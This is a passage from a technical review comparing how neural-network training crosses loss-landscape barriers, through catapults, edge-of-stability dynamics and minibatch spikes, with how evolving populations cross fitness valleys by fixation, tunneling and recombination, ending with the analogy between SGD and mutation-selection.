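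Loss spikes in ordinary training follow a similar pattern. In *Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the extra loss during a spike lay in at most ten directions, while the loss in the remaining directions kept falling. The curvature was lower after each spike. The loss could return quickly to its earlier level because most of what the network had learned was undisturbed. This fits a bounce across a single valley but does not rule out a change of basin.

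### The edge of stability

In a catapult, the learning rate is too large for the initial curvature. But training can also begin in a stable region and reach the threshold later, because the sharpness of neural networks tends to rise during training. The cause of this progressive sharpening is unknown.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, show a typical case in which an image network was trained by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then swung along the sharpest direction, a little farther each time, until the loss rose. The run moved to a region where the sharpness was below 200 instead of diverging, and the swings died down. The sharpness then rose again and the cycle repeated, but the loss still fell over many cycles.

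*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the sharpness in such a run stayed near 2/η, as if training were minimizing the loss under a cap on the sharpness. The run did not jump to a much flatter region and remain there, though one might expect it to.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, traced the sudden drops in sharpness to variation in the curvature. Suppose the weights alternate between two points at a distance x on either side of a center, along the sharpest direction. The large slopes at the two points are nearly opposite, so they mostly cancel over two steps, leaving the slope at the center plus x²/2 times the gradient of the sharpness. Gradient descent moves against this sum, so the oscillation pushes the weights toward lower sharpness, and doubling x makes the push four times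 as strong.

Farid writes the resulting feedback as two equations for the swing q and the sharpness λ:

new q = (1 − ηλ) × q,

new λ = λ + η × (α − bq²),

where α is the rate of progressive sharpening and b is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. If α = 1 and b = 100, the two effects balance at a swing of 0.1. When the sharpness first passes 2/η, the swing is usually much smaller than that and needs time to grow, so the sharpness overshoots the threshold. The swing then overshoots in turn, pulling the sharpness below 2/η, and shrinks again.

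All of this can happen within one valley. In *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Gan (2026) separates the motion across a valley of minima from the motion along its floor. Across the valley, the weights settle into a stable alternation between two points if the walls have a suitable shape. Along the floor, they drift toward lower sharpness. Gan proves that when η is exactly at the threshold, a run that starts close enough to the floor converges to it. The proof applies only near one valley and assumes a single sharpest direction. However, in a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that Farid trained, two to six directions exceeded the threshold at once.

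Self-stabilization explains why the sharpness stays near the threshold but not why training gets there. Litman offers an explanation by summing the formula for the loss change over a whole run. The sum of d² × (2/η − r) over all steps equals twice the total fall in loss, which is finite. If the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit, the average of r, weighted by d², must therefore approach 2/η. For example, if η = 0.01, the loss falls by 2 and the squared step lengths add up to 1, the average r is 196. If they add up to only 0.05, the average is 120, so a run that settles early need not come near the edge.

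This argument concerns the curvature along the steps, which can differ from the sharpness. In Farid's transformer, the average curvature along the steps matched 2/η to within 0.2 per cent, while the sharpness was 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η.

Small models do not always end as close to the threshold as deep networks do. In matrix factorization, of which the two-weight network is the simplest case, the final sharpness is often well below 2/η. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, therefore constructed a different simple function and explained, with a proof, why gradient descent on it ends just under the threshold.

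### Averaging out the oscillation

The theory of minibatch noise treats training as continuous motion. Without the noise, its equations describe smooth descent with no overshooting. Several recent theories keep this convenient continuous description but include the effect of the oscillation that overshooting causes.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues describe the average path of the weights, which they call the central flow. When only one direction is at the threshold, the path follows

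velocity = −η × (gradient of loss + ½σ² × gradient of sharpness),

where σ² is the average squared swing. Its value is whatever holds the sharpness at 2/η. If the loss would otherwise pull the weights into a sharper region, the oscillation has to be large enough to cancel that part of the pull.

The loss along the central flow falls steadily even while the measured loss jumps up and down. Oscillation adds about σ²/η to the measured loss because the weights are mostly on the valley's walls rather than its floor, so the jumps are not climbs over a barrier. The learning rate can still influence which basin a run reaches, because the cap on sharpness diverts the path from the one very small steps would take. If the valley forks further down, the two paths may enter different branches without either having to climb.

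A model that holds the sharpness exactly at the cap leaves out the overshoot when a run first reaches it. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) instead uses three equations, for the center, direction and size of the oscillation. The center follows the average of the slopes at the oscillation's two ends. The direction turns toward the one with the greatest sharpness, and the size x grows at the rate (sharpness − 2/η) × x. With η = 0.02 and a sharpness of 105, the oscillation grows by a factor of 2.7 in ten steps. In simulations, these equations reproduced the initial spikes and the damped oscillation of the sharpness.

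A related model, rod flow, treats two successive settings of the weights as the ends of a moving rod. Marion objected that its original version misses the self-stabilization at the onset. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) corrects an error in that version and shows how rod flow relates to the central flow. The weights alternate between two sides of a center at every step, the size of the swing changes over many steps, and the center drifts more slowly still. Rod flow averages over only the alternation, while the central flow also averages over the changes in swing size. The paper extends both models to momentum and to Adam, for which the threshold applies to a rescaled sharpness. Both models describe full-batch training, and finding an equivalent of the central flow for minibatches is an open problem.

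### Certain and merely possible spikes

With minibatches, the curvature changes from step to step because each sample has its own. A learning rate may be too large for some samples and safe for the rest. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated when this leads to a large spike. They use the wide network of Lewkowycz and colleagues, but with several inputs of different sizes s, all with a target of 0. Each step uses one input, chosen at random, and changes the output f (for an input of size 1) and the curvature λ as follows:

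new f = (1 − ηλs² + η²s⁴f²/n) × f,

new λ = λ + (ηf²/n) × (ηλs⁴ − 4s²).

While f is small compared with the square root of n/η, λ hardly changes and each step multiplies f by 1 − ηλs². As on the hilltop in Ziyin and colleagues' example, whether the output typically grows or shrinks depends on the average logarithm of these factors,

G = average of ln|1 − ηλs²|.

If G is positive, a large spike is practically certain in a wide network. If G is negative but at least one input has a factor larger than 1 in magnitude, a spike is possible but not typical. If no factor is larger than 1 in magnitude, the output only shrinks, so no spike can occur.

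For two equally likely inputs with squared sizes 1 and 0.5, the results are:

| ηλ | Size of factor, larger input | Size of factor, smaller input | G | Large spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.14 | practically certain |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | borderline |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | −0.16 | possible |

At 3.2 the output typically grows by about 15 per cent per step, so it grows a millionfold in about 100 steps. At 2.8 it typically shrinks by about 15 per cent per step, and a spike requires drawing the larger input unusually often. The chance that the output ever grows by a factor M is roughly M^−θ, where θ is the positive number for which the average of |1 − ηλs²|^θ equals 1. At 2.8, θ is 0.60, so the chance is about 1.6 per cent for thousandfold growth and about 1 in 4,000 for millionfold growth.

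This power law makes large spikes much more likely than an exponential law would. A spike must reach an output of about √(n/η) before it changes the curvature appreciably. If the chance of such a spike fell exponentially with the width n, large networks would almost never produce one. Under the power law, doubling the width in the example lowers the chance by only about a fifth. Gess and Heydecker also give an example with three inputs in which the factor that governs the chance is still about 0.25 at a width of 10¹².

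Sampling can also prevent spikes. At ηλ = 2.8, full-batch training uses the average squared size, 0.75, so it multiplies the output by −1.1 at every step and always produces a catapult, while training on one input at a time usually does not. When ηλ is between 2 and 2.67, full-batch training is stable, and only the random draws can cause a spike. The order of the data also affects the chance of a spike. Using each drawn input twice in a row halves θ, which raises the chance of a thousandfold growth from 1.6 to about 13 per cent.

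Gess and Heydecker prove that a large drop in curvature without a large spike is exponentially unlikely in this model. They describe the spikes as the main way to escape sharp minima. But with linear units and targets of 0, the minima again form one connected set, so the escape leads to a flatter part of the same basin. The result shows that random sampling can trigger large moves that small steps would never make. Because the model has no barriers, it can't be used to estimate how often such moves cross one.

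### Warmup, high learning rates and decay

A typical learning-rate schedule starts low and rises (warmup), stays high for a long time and then falls (decay). Warmup matters because the highest usable learning rate depends on the current curvature. In the model of Lewkowycz and colleagues, a network with an initial curvature of 1 diverges at any learning rate above 4. At a learning rate of 3, a catapult reduces the curvature to below 2/3 and so raises the limit above 6. A learning rate of 5 would have made the network diverge at the start, but now it causes only another catapult.

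*Catapults in SGD* reports this effect in two five-layer networks trained on full batches of images. Raising the learning rate in stages set off a series of catapults, and training would have diverged if it had started at the final learning rate. Real warmup is usually gradual, so the curvature may fall in smaller bounces. Either way, the change in these models takes place along a valley.

During the long phase at a high learning rate η, the stability threshold of 2/η keeps training out of sharp regions. Decaying the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the highest stable sharpness from 20 to 200. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that sharpness starts to climb immediately after such a drop and stops only at the new threshold. The weights can then follow the valley into sharper parts that were previously unstable, without changing basins.

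A schedule's early learning rate can also affect which basin the run ends in. In the example with the pit and the bowl, a learning rate of 0.2 carries the run into the bowl. If the rate then drops to 0.1, the pit becomes stable again, but the run stays in the bowl. A run at 0.1 throughout would have ended in the pit.

Minibatch noise is another reason to start with a high learning rate and end with a low one. Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, modelled training as continuous motion with uniform noise whose strength depends on the learning rate. On a surface with several basins, the weights approach their long-run distribution at a rate proportional to exp(−2H/η), where η is the learning rate and H is the hardest climb out of any basin other than the lowest. Halving the learning rate squares this already small factor, much as in Kramers' formula, so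 a run needs a high learning rate to cross between basins. But a high learning rate also keeps the weights moving well above the bottom of whichever basin they are in, so it must be lowered for them to reach the bottom of the last one.

### How early wandering selects a valley

Shi, Su and Jordan assume that the landscape stays the same during training, but the weights move through regions with different barriers and curvature. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that the weights wander between valleys early in training and then can no longer switch.

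To find out which valley a run was in, Yang and colleagues saved its weights at various times and continued training from each copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without minibatch noise, each continuation went down into the nearest valley. They then compared which test images each endpoint misclassified. The endpoints from early copies differed considerably, while those from later copies made mostly the same errors. They call the time after which all endpoints are similar the freezing time.

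A repeat of the experiment on handwritten digits used learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500. Freezing came later when the noise was stronger, with time measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. The noisier runs also ended in flatter places on average. The evidence that the endpoints lie in different basins is less direct. The loss rises on paths drawn between them, but a path with a lower barrier may exist, and two points in one long valley can also make different errors.

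Yang and colleagues explain the result with a two-dimensional model in which a single valley forks into two as training proceeds. The two branches are equally deep, but one is flatter. As the barrier between them grows from zero, both branches become flatter, which weakens the noise because it is proportional to the curvature. Crossings are therefore common just after the fork and later practically stop.

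As in Xie and colleagues' theory, runs leave the sharper branch more readily and collect in the flatter one. At a fixed point along the valley, stronger noise weakens this preference by making the two branches more alike. But stronger noise also lets runs keep crossing for longer, until the barrier is higher and the preference is stronger. In the model, this second effect is larger. When one branch is twice as flat as the other, quadrupling the noise strength doubles the odds of ending in the flatter branch, for example from 4:1 to 8:1.

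Just after the fork in this model, a small push from the noise can move the weights from one branch to the other. Later, once the weights are at the bottom of one branch, moving toward the other raises the loss. The selection therefore doesn't require climbing the barrier at its final height. It also doesn't depend on overshooting, because neither branch is ever too sharp for the learning rate. The learning-rate schedule controls how long the noise stays strong enough to move the weights between branches. Dropping the rate early fixes the choice while the preference for the flatter branch is still weak, whereas dropping it after freezing mainly lets the weights settle in the branch they already occupy.

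## Theory: how populations cross fitness valleys

Population size strongly affects how long it takes to cross a fitness valley. In a very small population, drift can spread a harmful mutation to every member. A very large population produces so many mutants that one of them soon acquires the second mutation. Populations in between have neither advantage and can take hundreds of times longer.

The main example below uses the two-mutation model of Weissman and colleagues. Each mutation occurs with probability μ = 10⁻⁶ per individual per generation. The single mutant's disadvantage δ and the double mutant's advantage s are both 0.01.

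### Sequential fixation

In the simplest model of drift, each member of a new generation copies the genes of a randomly chosen member of the previous one. If a share x of a population of size N carries a mutation, that share changes each generation by a random amount with variance x(1 − x)/N. A mutation carried by 10 per cent of the population typically gains or loses 3 percentage points per generation when N is 100, but only 0.03 points when N is a million. These changes have no preferred direction, so Bovier and Kraut (2026) remark in *Stochastic individual-based models* that "genetic diffusion" would be a better name than drift.

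Selection adds a steady pull against the harmful mutation. The chance that the descendants of one new mutant take over the whole population is

ρ = (e^δ − 1)/(e^(Nδ) − 1).

If Nδ is far below 1, ρ is close to 1/N, the same as for a neutral mutation. If Nδ is well above 1, ρ is roughly δ × e^(−Nδ), so it falls exponentially as Nδ grows. In the main example, the chance is about 1 in 170 for a population of 100, 1 in 15,000 for 500 and 1 in 2.2 million for 1,000.

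New single mutants appear at a rate of Nμ per generation. Once one of them has taken over, the second mutation must occur and spread. Its advantage is now s + δ, because it competes only with single mutants. The average wait for both steps is

τ = 1/(Nμρ) + 1/(Nμ(s + δ)).

For a population of 100, the first step takes about 1.7 million generations and the second about 500,000. The formula leaves out mutations back to the original genotype, which would roughly double the wait if they were as frequent as forward mutations.

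Sequential fixation can also lead to a genotype less fit than the original. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) points out that the whole population first drops to a lower fitness and then climbs from there. From an intermediate with fitness 0.99, selection favors a next mutant with fitness 0.995, even though the original genotype had fitness 1. In stochastic tunneling, the next mutant competes with the original genotype, so it must make up for the whole loss in a single step.

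### Stochastic tunneling

Each single mutant has a chance μ per generation of producing a double mutant. Drift eliminates all but a fraction s of double-mutant lineages before they can take over the population. Each single mutant therefore has a chance μs per generation, here 1 in 100 million, of starting a double-mutant lineage that takes over.

Whether the lineage succeeds depends on how many such chances it gets before it dies out. Weissman and colleagues call this number the lineage's weight, and calculate it by adding up the living members in every generation. A lineage with five members in each of three generations has a weight of 15. In the example, a lineage needs a weight of around 100 million to be likely to succeed.

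If the single mutation is neutral, a lineage has about a 1/T chance of surviving for T generations. A lineage that survives that long typically grows to about T members, so its weight is about T². One lineage in 100 lasts for 100 generations and reaches a weight of 10,000, which gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Such lineages contribute about one success per million new mutants. Only one lineage in 10,000 lasts for 10,000 generations, but it reaches a weight of 100 million and will probably succeed. These long-lived lineages contribute about a hundred times as many successes, so they account for most crossings. The chance of success per new mutant is therefore roughly 1 in 10,000, or √(μs).

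If the single mutation is harmful, selection prevents lineages from growing much beyond 1/δ members, which is 100 in the example. About one lineage in 100 reaches that size. Its weight is then around 10,000, and its chance of producing a successful double mutant is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance per lineage is therefore 1 in a million, or μs/δ.

A single equation gives both results. Let p be the chance that a single mutant has descendants who cross the valley. It dies at rate 1, which loses p. It divides at rate 1 − δ, and since either daughter may succeed, this raises the chance from p to 2p − p². At rate μs, it produces a successful double mutant, which raises the chance to 1. These gains and losses must balance on average, so for small p

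p² + δp = μs.

The solution is close to √(μs) when δ is much smaller than 2√(μs), and close to μs/δ when δ is much larger. In the example, 2√(μs) is 0.0002, so a mutation that lowers fitness by only 0.00001 is effectively neutral for tunneling, even in a population of a million, where it has almost no chance of spreading through the whole population by drift.

New lineages appear at a rate of Nμ, so the average wait for a successful one is 1/(Nμp). With a million individuals, one lineage appears per generation, and the wait is about 10⁴ generations if the intermediate is neutral and 10⁶ if δ is 0.01. When the intermediate is harmful, the successful lineage lasts about 100 generations and rarely has more than about 100 members, so at least 99.99 per cent of the population keeps the original genotype until the double mutant spreads.

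Weissman and colleagues checked their formulas against 500 simulations per setting. The two agreed closely, except that for neutral intermediates the formulas were accurate only to about 30 per cent when Nμ was near 1. The wait of 10⁴ generations is therefore a rough estimate. It also leaves out the several thousand generations during which the successful lineage drifts before it produces the double mutant.

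In still larger populations, single mutants are always present. With 100 million individuals and δ = 0.01, mutation and selection balance at about 10,000 single mutants. They produce one double mutant every 100 generations, and one in 100 of those succeeds, so the wait is 10,000 generations. With a neutral intermediate, the wait is about 1,250 generations. A fitness disadvantage of 0.01 therefore lengthens the wait only eightfold, compared with about a hundredfold in a population of a million.

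### The slowest population size

The two routes depend on population size in opposite ways. For δ = 0.01, their average waits in generations are:

| Population size | Sequential fixation | Stochastic tunneling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 million | 10 billion |
| 500 | 29 million | 2 billion |
| 1,000 | 2.2 billion | 1 billion |
| 10,000 | about 10⁴⁷ | 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | effectively never | 1 million |

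Tunneling becomes the faster route when p exceeds ρ. For a neutral intermediate, this happens at a population size of 1/√(μs), or 10,000. For a clearly harmful one, the threshold is approximately

N = (1/δ) × ln(δ²/(μs)),

or about 920 in the example. Near this size, both routes are slow. A population of 1,000 needs several hundred million generations, while populations of 100 and of a million both need one or two million.

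The routes also respond differently to the depth of the valley. In a population of 1,000, doubling δ from 0.01 to 0.02 makes the wait for the intermediate to fix about 11,000 times longer, increasing it from 2.2 billion to 24 trillion generations. Tunneling takes only twice as long, because the intermediate lineage just has to survive until it produces the double mutant, without displacing the rest of the population.

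### Wider valleys and alternative routes

Some adaptations need three or more mutations before there is any benefit. The same equation applies, with the next mutant's probability of success in place of s. With two neutral intermediates, a double mutant succeeds with probability √(μs), or 10⁻⁴. A single mutant therefore succeeds with probability √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴), or 10⁻⁵. The additional mutation has a one in a million chance of occurring per generation, but it makes success only ten times less likely, because a neutral lineage that happens to grow very large produces so many mutants that some of their lineages also grow large.

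If the intermediates are harmful, no lineage can grow that large. Each additional mutation required multiplies the chance of success by μ/δ, which is 1 in 10,000 in the example. Widening a valley therefore slows crossing much more when the valley is also deep. For a population of a million, requiring a third mutation raises the wait from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ generations if the intermediates are harmful, but only from about 10⁴ to 10⁵ if they are neutral.

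A population can also use both routes in the same valley. With two neutral intermediates, tunneling all the way requires more than about 100,000 individuals. In populations of 10,000 to 100,000, the first mutation usually spreads to everyone by drift, and the population then tunnels through the rest of the valley. The first step takes about a million generations regardless of population size.

So far, the mutations have had to occur in one fixed order and lead to one particular genotype. Suppose that 100 different second mutations would each combine with the first to give the same benefit. Crossing becomes 100 times as fast if the intermediate is harmful, because a small lineage has 100 times as many ways to succeed, but only ten times as fast if the intermediate is neutral. A neutral lineage now needs a hundredth of the weight, so it has to grow to only a tenth of the size, and it is ten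 times as likely to reach it.

### Competition with uphill mutations

A population facing a valley may also have a directly beneficial mutation available. If its advantage is 0.01, each new mutant has about a 1 in 100 chance of taking over. The first step of a two-mutation change with a neutral intermediate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to success. The two-mutation route would therefore be just as common if there were 100 times as many such first steps as directly beneficial mutations. Weissman and colleagues consider this plausible because there are vastly more pairs of mutations than single ones, but very little is known about what fraction of the pairs is beneficial.

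Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, calculated which route wins when a population can take only one. A directly beneficial mutation leads to a modest peak and a dead end, while a valley separates the population from a higher peak. In a small population with equal mutation rates, the chance of crossing the valley is

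1/[1 + (π_u/π_i) × (1 + π_b/π_v)].

Here π_u is the chance that a single uphill mutant takes over the original population, and π_i is the chance that a single intermediate does. Once the intermediate has taken over, π_b is the chance that a single mutant back to the original genotype takes over the new population, and π_v is the chance that a single double mutant does.

Suppose the mutation rates are 10⁻⁶, the uphill mutation has an advantage of 0.01, the intermediate has a disadvantage of 0.01, and the double mutant has an advantage of 0.1. A population of 10 has about a 36 per cent chance of crossing the valley, because drift is so strong that a helpful mutation is hardly more likely to spread than a harmful one. The chance falls to 11 per cent for a population of 100, and to only about 0.1 per cent for populations between 1,000 and 10,000.

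In much larger populations, the chance of crossing the valley rises again. The uphill mutation appears almost immediately, but it needs about 900 generations to become common. Meanwhile, the rest of the population produces intermediates, and some of these produce double mutants, which grow faster than the uphill mutants and can overtake them. The chance is roughly 15 per cent for 10 million individuals and 80 per cent for 100 million.

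Ochs and Desai therefore describe populations of intermediate size as the greediest, meaning that they are the most likely to take an immediate improvement even if it leads to a dead end. Ochs and Desai confirmed the pattern in simulations with 1,000 trials per setting. The result depends on the assumption that the two routes exclude each other. If a population could take the uphill mutation first and cross the valley later, the uphill route would only delay the crossing.

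### Recombination

In a sexual population, recombination can bring together two mutations that arose in different individuals, but it can also separate them again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, worked out the balance between these effects. Let r be the chance per generation of recombination between the two genes, and let s be the double mutant's selective advantage. When r is small, recombination produces double mutants at a rate proportional to r, and each has a chance of about s − r of taking over without being split up. The rate of crossing is therefore roughly proportional to r(s − r), so the population crosses fastest with a little recombination, when r is about half of s.

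How much recombination helps depends on the intermediates. In one of their examples with nearly neutral intermediates, varying the recombination rate r over seven orders of magnitude changed the crossing time only about twofold. In another, with more harmful intermediates and 100 million individuals, the best rate made crossing about 20 times faster than in an asexual population, while frequent recombination made it about 200 times slower.

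When r is much larger than s, recombination breaks up double mutants faster than they can spread. A mutation in one gene is then useful only if the other mutation is already common enough for the two to meet often. If δ is much smaller than s, both mutations must drift to a frequency of about δ/s before selection starts to favor them. The average wait grows roughly as

exp(Nδ²/s),

an exponential law like Kramers' formula. For δ = 0.001 and s = 0.05, the mutations must each reach about 2 per cent of the population. The exponential factor is about 7 for 100,000 individuals and about 500 million for a million. Larger populations tunnel faster if they are asexual, but with frequent recombination a larger size can make a deep valley practically impossible to cross.

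### Small groups and Wright's shifting balance

Dividing a large population into small groups keeps drift strong within each group while many groups try to cross the valley at once. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, studied when this makes an asexual population cross faster. In the best case, the groups evolve almost independently until one crosses, and its double mutants then spread to the others by migration. With D equal groups, the first crossing then takes on average 1/D as long as it would in a single group.

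Dividing a population into D equal groups does not speed up valley crossing if the groups are large enough to tunnel. Tunneling time is inversely proportional to population size, so each group takes D times as long as the undivided population, which cancels the benefit of D attempts. Subdivision helps substantially only if the groups cross by sequential fixation.

In the main example, an undivided population of 10,000 takes about 100 million generations to tunnel across the valley. When the population is split into 20 groups of 500, each group takes an average of 29 million generations to cross, but the fastest takes only about 1.5 million. At best, subdivision makes the first crossing more than 60 times as fast.

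Migration must be rare enough not to disturb the crossing. After the harmful intermediate has taken over a group of 500, the second mutation takes about 100,000 generations to arrive and spread. Each immigrant with the original genotype has a fitness advantage of 0.01, so its descendants have about a 1 in 100 chance of taking over the group. If immigrants arrive more often than about once per 1,000 generations, the original genotype will usually replace the intermediate before the second mutation spreads. But if migration is too rare, the double mutants take too long to reach the other groups, so only a limited range of migration rates gives the full benefit.

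Wright's shifting-balance theory also relies on small groups. In its three phases, a group drifts into a valley, selection moves it up a new peak, and the new gene combination spreads through the species. Wright also gave an important role to groups growing, dying out and being refounded by others, but Bitbol and Schwab leave these processes out.

In the best-known critique of the theory, *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* (1997), Coyne, Barton and Turelli accept that the first two phases can occur under some conditions, but argue that populations often move between peaks without drift. They find greater problems with the third phase, because barriers to gene flow often prevent the spread of adaptations that required drift. In theory, recombination also hinders this spread, because when migrants with both mutations mate with residents who have neither, many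 of their descendants inherit only one and are less fit. Critics also object that Wright's claim about how often drift takes populations across valleys is difficult to test, because it is very hard to show that this has happened in a natural population.

Wade and Goodnight defended Wright's approach in 1998, as did Peck and colleagues, and the critics replied in 2000. Plutynski notes in *Parsimony and the Fisher–Wright debate* that the side closer to Fisher appealed explicitly to parsimony, the preference for the simpler explanation. Parsimony is a reason to ask for evidence of drift before assuming it, but it is not evidence that drift played no part. Coyne writes in *Teaching Evolution* that the critique reduced enthusiasm for the theory, though he calls this estimate biased, and adds that Wright's colleague James Crow stopped accepting it. Bitbol and Schwab's calculation supports the idea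 that subdivision can speed up crossing, but only in a limited range of conditions. It assumes asexual reproduction, so mating between migrants and residents cannot break up a new combination of mutations.

### Changing environments and variable traits

The fitness of a genotype can change with the seasons or with the dose of a drug. Esser and Kraut (2025), in *Crossing a Fitness Valley in a Changing Environment*, analyze large asexual populations in an environment that cycles through a fixed set of phases. If the intermediates are harmful in every phase, the crossing rate is the average of the rates in each phase, weighted by phase length. Because tunneling depends on 1/δ, this average is not the same as the rate calculated from the average fitness deficit δ.

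Suppose the intermediate's fitness disadvantage alternates between 0.002 and 0.018, in phases of equal length that last much longer than a typical lineage. The average disadvantage is 0.01, but crossing is 2.8 times as fast as with a constant disadvantage of 0.01, and most crossings happen while the valley is shallow.

The timing of the last mutation matters too. If the final genotype is beneficial on average but harmful in some phases, a mutant that appears just before a harmful phase may die out. Esser and Kraut therefore count only the arrival times after which the mutant's accumulated growth stays positive throughout the following cycle.

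Crossing can be much faster if one intermediate is beneficial during part of the cycle, even if it is harmful on average. Esser and Kraut call this a pit stop. The lineage can grow by selection during the good phase, so drift alone no longer has to make it large. A lineage that grows by 5 per cent per generation for 100 generations becomes about 130 times as large before conditions become unfavourable. In the most likely crossing, the mutant arises at the beginning of the good phase, and the next mutation occurs near the end of that phase, when the lineage is largest.

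Even in a constant environment, individuals with the same genes can differ in their traits, or phenotypes. Mohanty, Sappington and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty*, studied a valley in which the intermediate genotype usually produces a low-fitness phenotype, but with a small probability π produces one as fit as the original. They call this a phenotypic bridge. Offspring draw their phenotype anew at birth, so the average fitness of the intermediate, relative to the original genotype, is

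θ = π + γ(1 − π),

where γ is the relative fitness of its usual phenotype. In this model, the genotype beyond the valley is as fit as the original, and the population is infinite, so there is no wait for a lucky lineage. The time for the two genotypes to approach equal numbers is approximately (1 − θ)/(θμ²) when mutations are rare.

A 5 per cent chance of the better phenotype shortens this time by a factor of about six if the usual phenotype has a fitness of 0.01, but by only about 5 per cent if that fitness is 0.99. Mohanty and colleagues likewise found, both in their exact formula and in simulations, that the effect is largest in the deepest valleys, where nearly all carriers of the intermediate genotype would otherwise leave almost no offspring.

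Nongenetic differences may also last for several generations. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* found in simulations that these lasting differences increase the rate of valley crossing. If a harmful mutation arises in an individual with an unusually favorable inherited state, its lineage can still grow for a while, which gives the second mutation more chances to occur.

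## Theory compared: where the two kinds of crossing match and differ

Under some simplifying assumptions, an evolving population and a noisy training run follow the same equations. Increasing the population size then has the same effect as increasing the batch size, because both reduce noise and make crossing a valley take exponentially longer. But these assumptions exclude stochastic tunneling, which gets faster as the population grows, and the long steps that let gradient descent jump over a barrier.

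### Populations that move as one genotype

When mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next arises, almost all individuals share one genotype. The population then moves from genotype to genotype much as a training run moves from one setting of the weights to another. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, found a precise mathematical analogy between such populations and physical systems at a fixed temperature. As *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* explains, population size corresponds to inverse temperature, and the logarithm of fitness corresponds to negative energy.

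If mutation itself favors no genotype, the share of time that the population spends at each one is, in the long run, proportional to

fitness^ν,

where the exponent ν grows with population size. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* gives N − 1 or N − 2 for two versions of a model in which one individual dies at a time and another's offspring takes its place. With ν = 500, a population spends about 145 times as long at a genotype with fitness 1.01 as at one with fitness 1. With ν = 1,000, the ratio is about 21,000.

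Under uniform noise, a network's weights follow a law of the same form, and the chance of finding them at a point falls off as exp(−loss/D). Comparing the two formulas suggests that ν corresponds to 1/D, or 2B/(ησ²). The earlier example of a training run with a temperature of 0.01 would then wander like a population with ν = 100, and doubling the batch size would have the same effect as doubling the population size.

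Sella and Hirsh also found that, in the long run, harmful mutations take over exactly as often as beneficial ones. Any one harmful mutation is less likely to take over, but the population spends more time at the fitter genotype, where such mutations can arise. Similarly, a long enough training run with two basins and uniform noise would move to the higher minimum as often as it moved back, though it would spend less time there. Few training runs last that long at a constant temperature.

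*Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites* states the main assumption that the average time between new mutations must exceed the time one mutation takes to spread or vanish. In the main example of the previous section, a population of 100 gets a particular mutation about once in 10,000 generations and easily meets this condition, but a population of a million gets one every generation and does not. The condition excludes tunneling by definition, because tunneling requires a second mutation while the first is still rare.

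*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* questions whether population size should count as the inverse temperature. It uses a separate "evolutionary temperature" because population size and inverse temperature are proportional only while the environment stays fixed. Similarly, batch size alone does not determine the temperature of training.

### Gradient descent as a limit of mutation and selection

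A short calculation connects selection to the gradient directly. A parent with n continuous traits, which could be the weights of a network, produces a mutant at a small distance r in a random direction. The mutant replaces the parent with a probability that rises with its fitness advantage. For small advantages, this probability is proportional to 1 + c × (advantage), where c measures the strength of selection. Every mutation is as likely as its exact opposite, so without selection the steps would average to zero. With selection, the average successful step is

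(cr²/n) × (gradient of fitness).

The population therefore climbs the gradient on average, with a learning rate of cr²/n, but single steps are mostly random. If n = 1,000, r = 0.01, c = 100 and the gradient has length 1, each step has length 0.01, but the steps average to a move a thousandth as long. Over many steps, the population moves uphill in fitness, with added uniform noise at a temperature of 1/(2c). If the probability of replacement is the chance that a mutation spreads through a population, c grows in proportion to population size, in agreement with Sella and Hirsh.

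The calculation is sound, and some people describe it as a proof that natural selection is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent. Critics object that the method it yields differs from the one used to train networks.

Their first objection concerns the noise. Suppose two weights have an average slope of zero, but every training example pushes both up or both down. Minibatch noise then always moves them together. In the mutation model they move independently, because mutations have no preferred direction and selection depends only on the average slope. One reply is that real environments vary too. If each generation experiences a random sample of conditions, selection can also push two traits in the same direction at once. That would restore the correlations, but only by adding a kind of noise that the original calculation leaves out.

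The two processes also differ in step size. Plain gradient descent takes longer steps where the slope is steeper, but if selection accepted every improvement and rejected everything else, its average step would be the same length on gentle and steep slopes. Defenders of the analogy reply that Adam and other practical methods also rescale their steps, so such a rule belongs to the same family. This is a fair reply if the claim is only that both processes follow the local slope. It doesn't help much with barrier crossing, because the waiting time depends on these details of noise and step size.

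The calculation also requires infinitesimal steps, which rule out overshooting and catapults. When steps have finite length, selection acts on the mutant's fitness after the step, while gradient descent uses only the slope at the starting point and accepts the step regardless of the resulting loss.

Finally, a large population on a complicated surface would tend to split into groups that climb in different directions, like many separate training runs. Defenders of the comparison can assume that enough genetic mixing holds the population together, but this assumption removes the separate lineages that large asexual populations need for tunneling.

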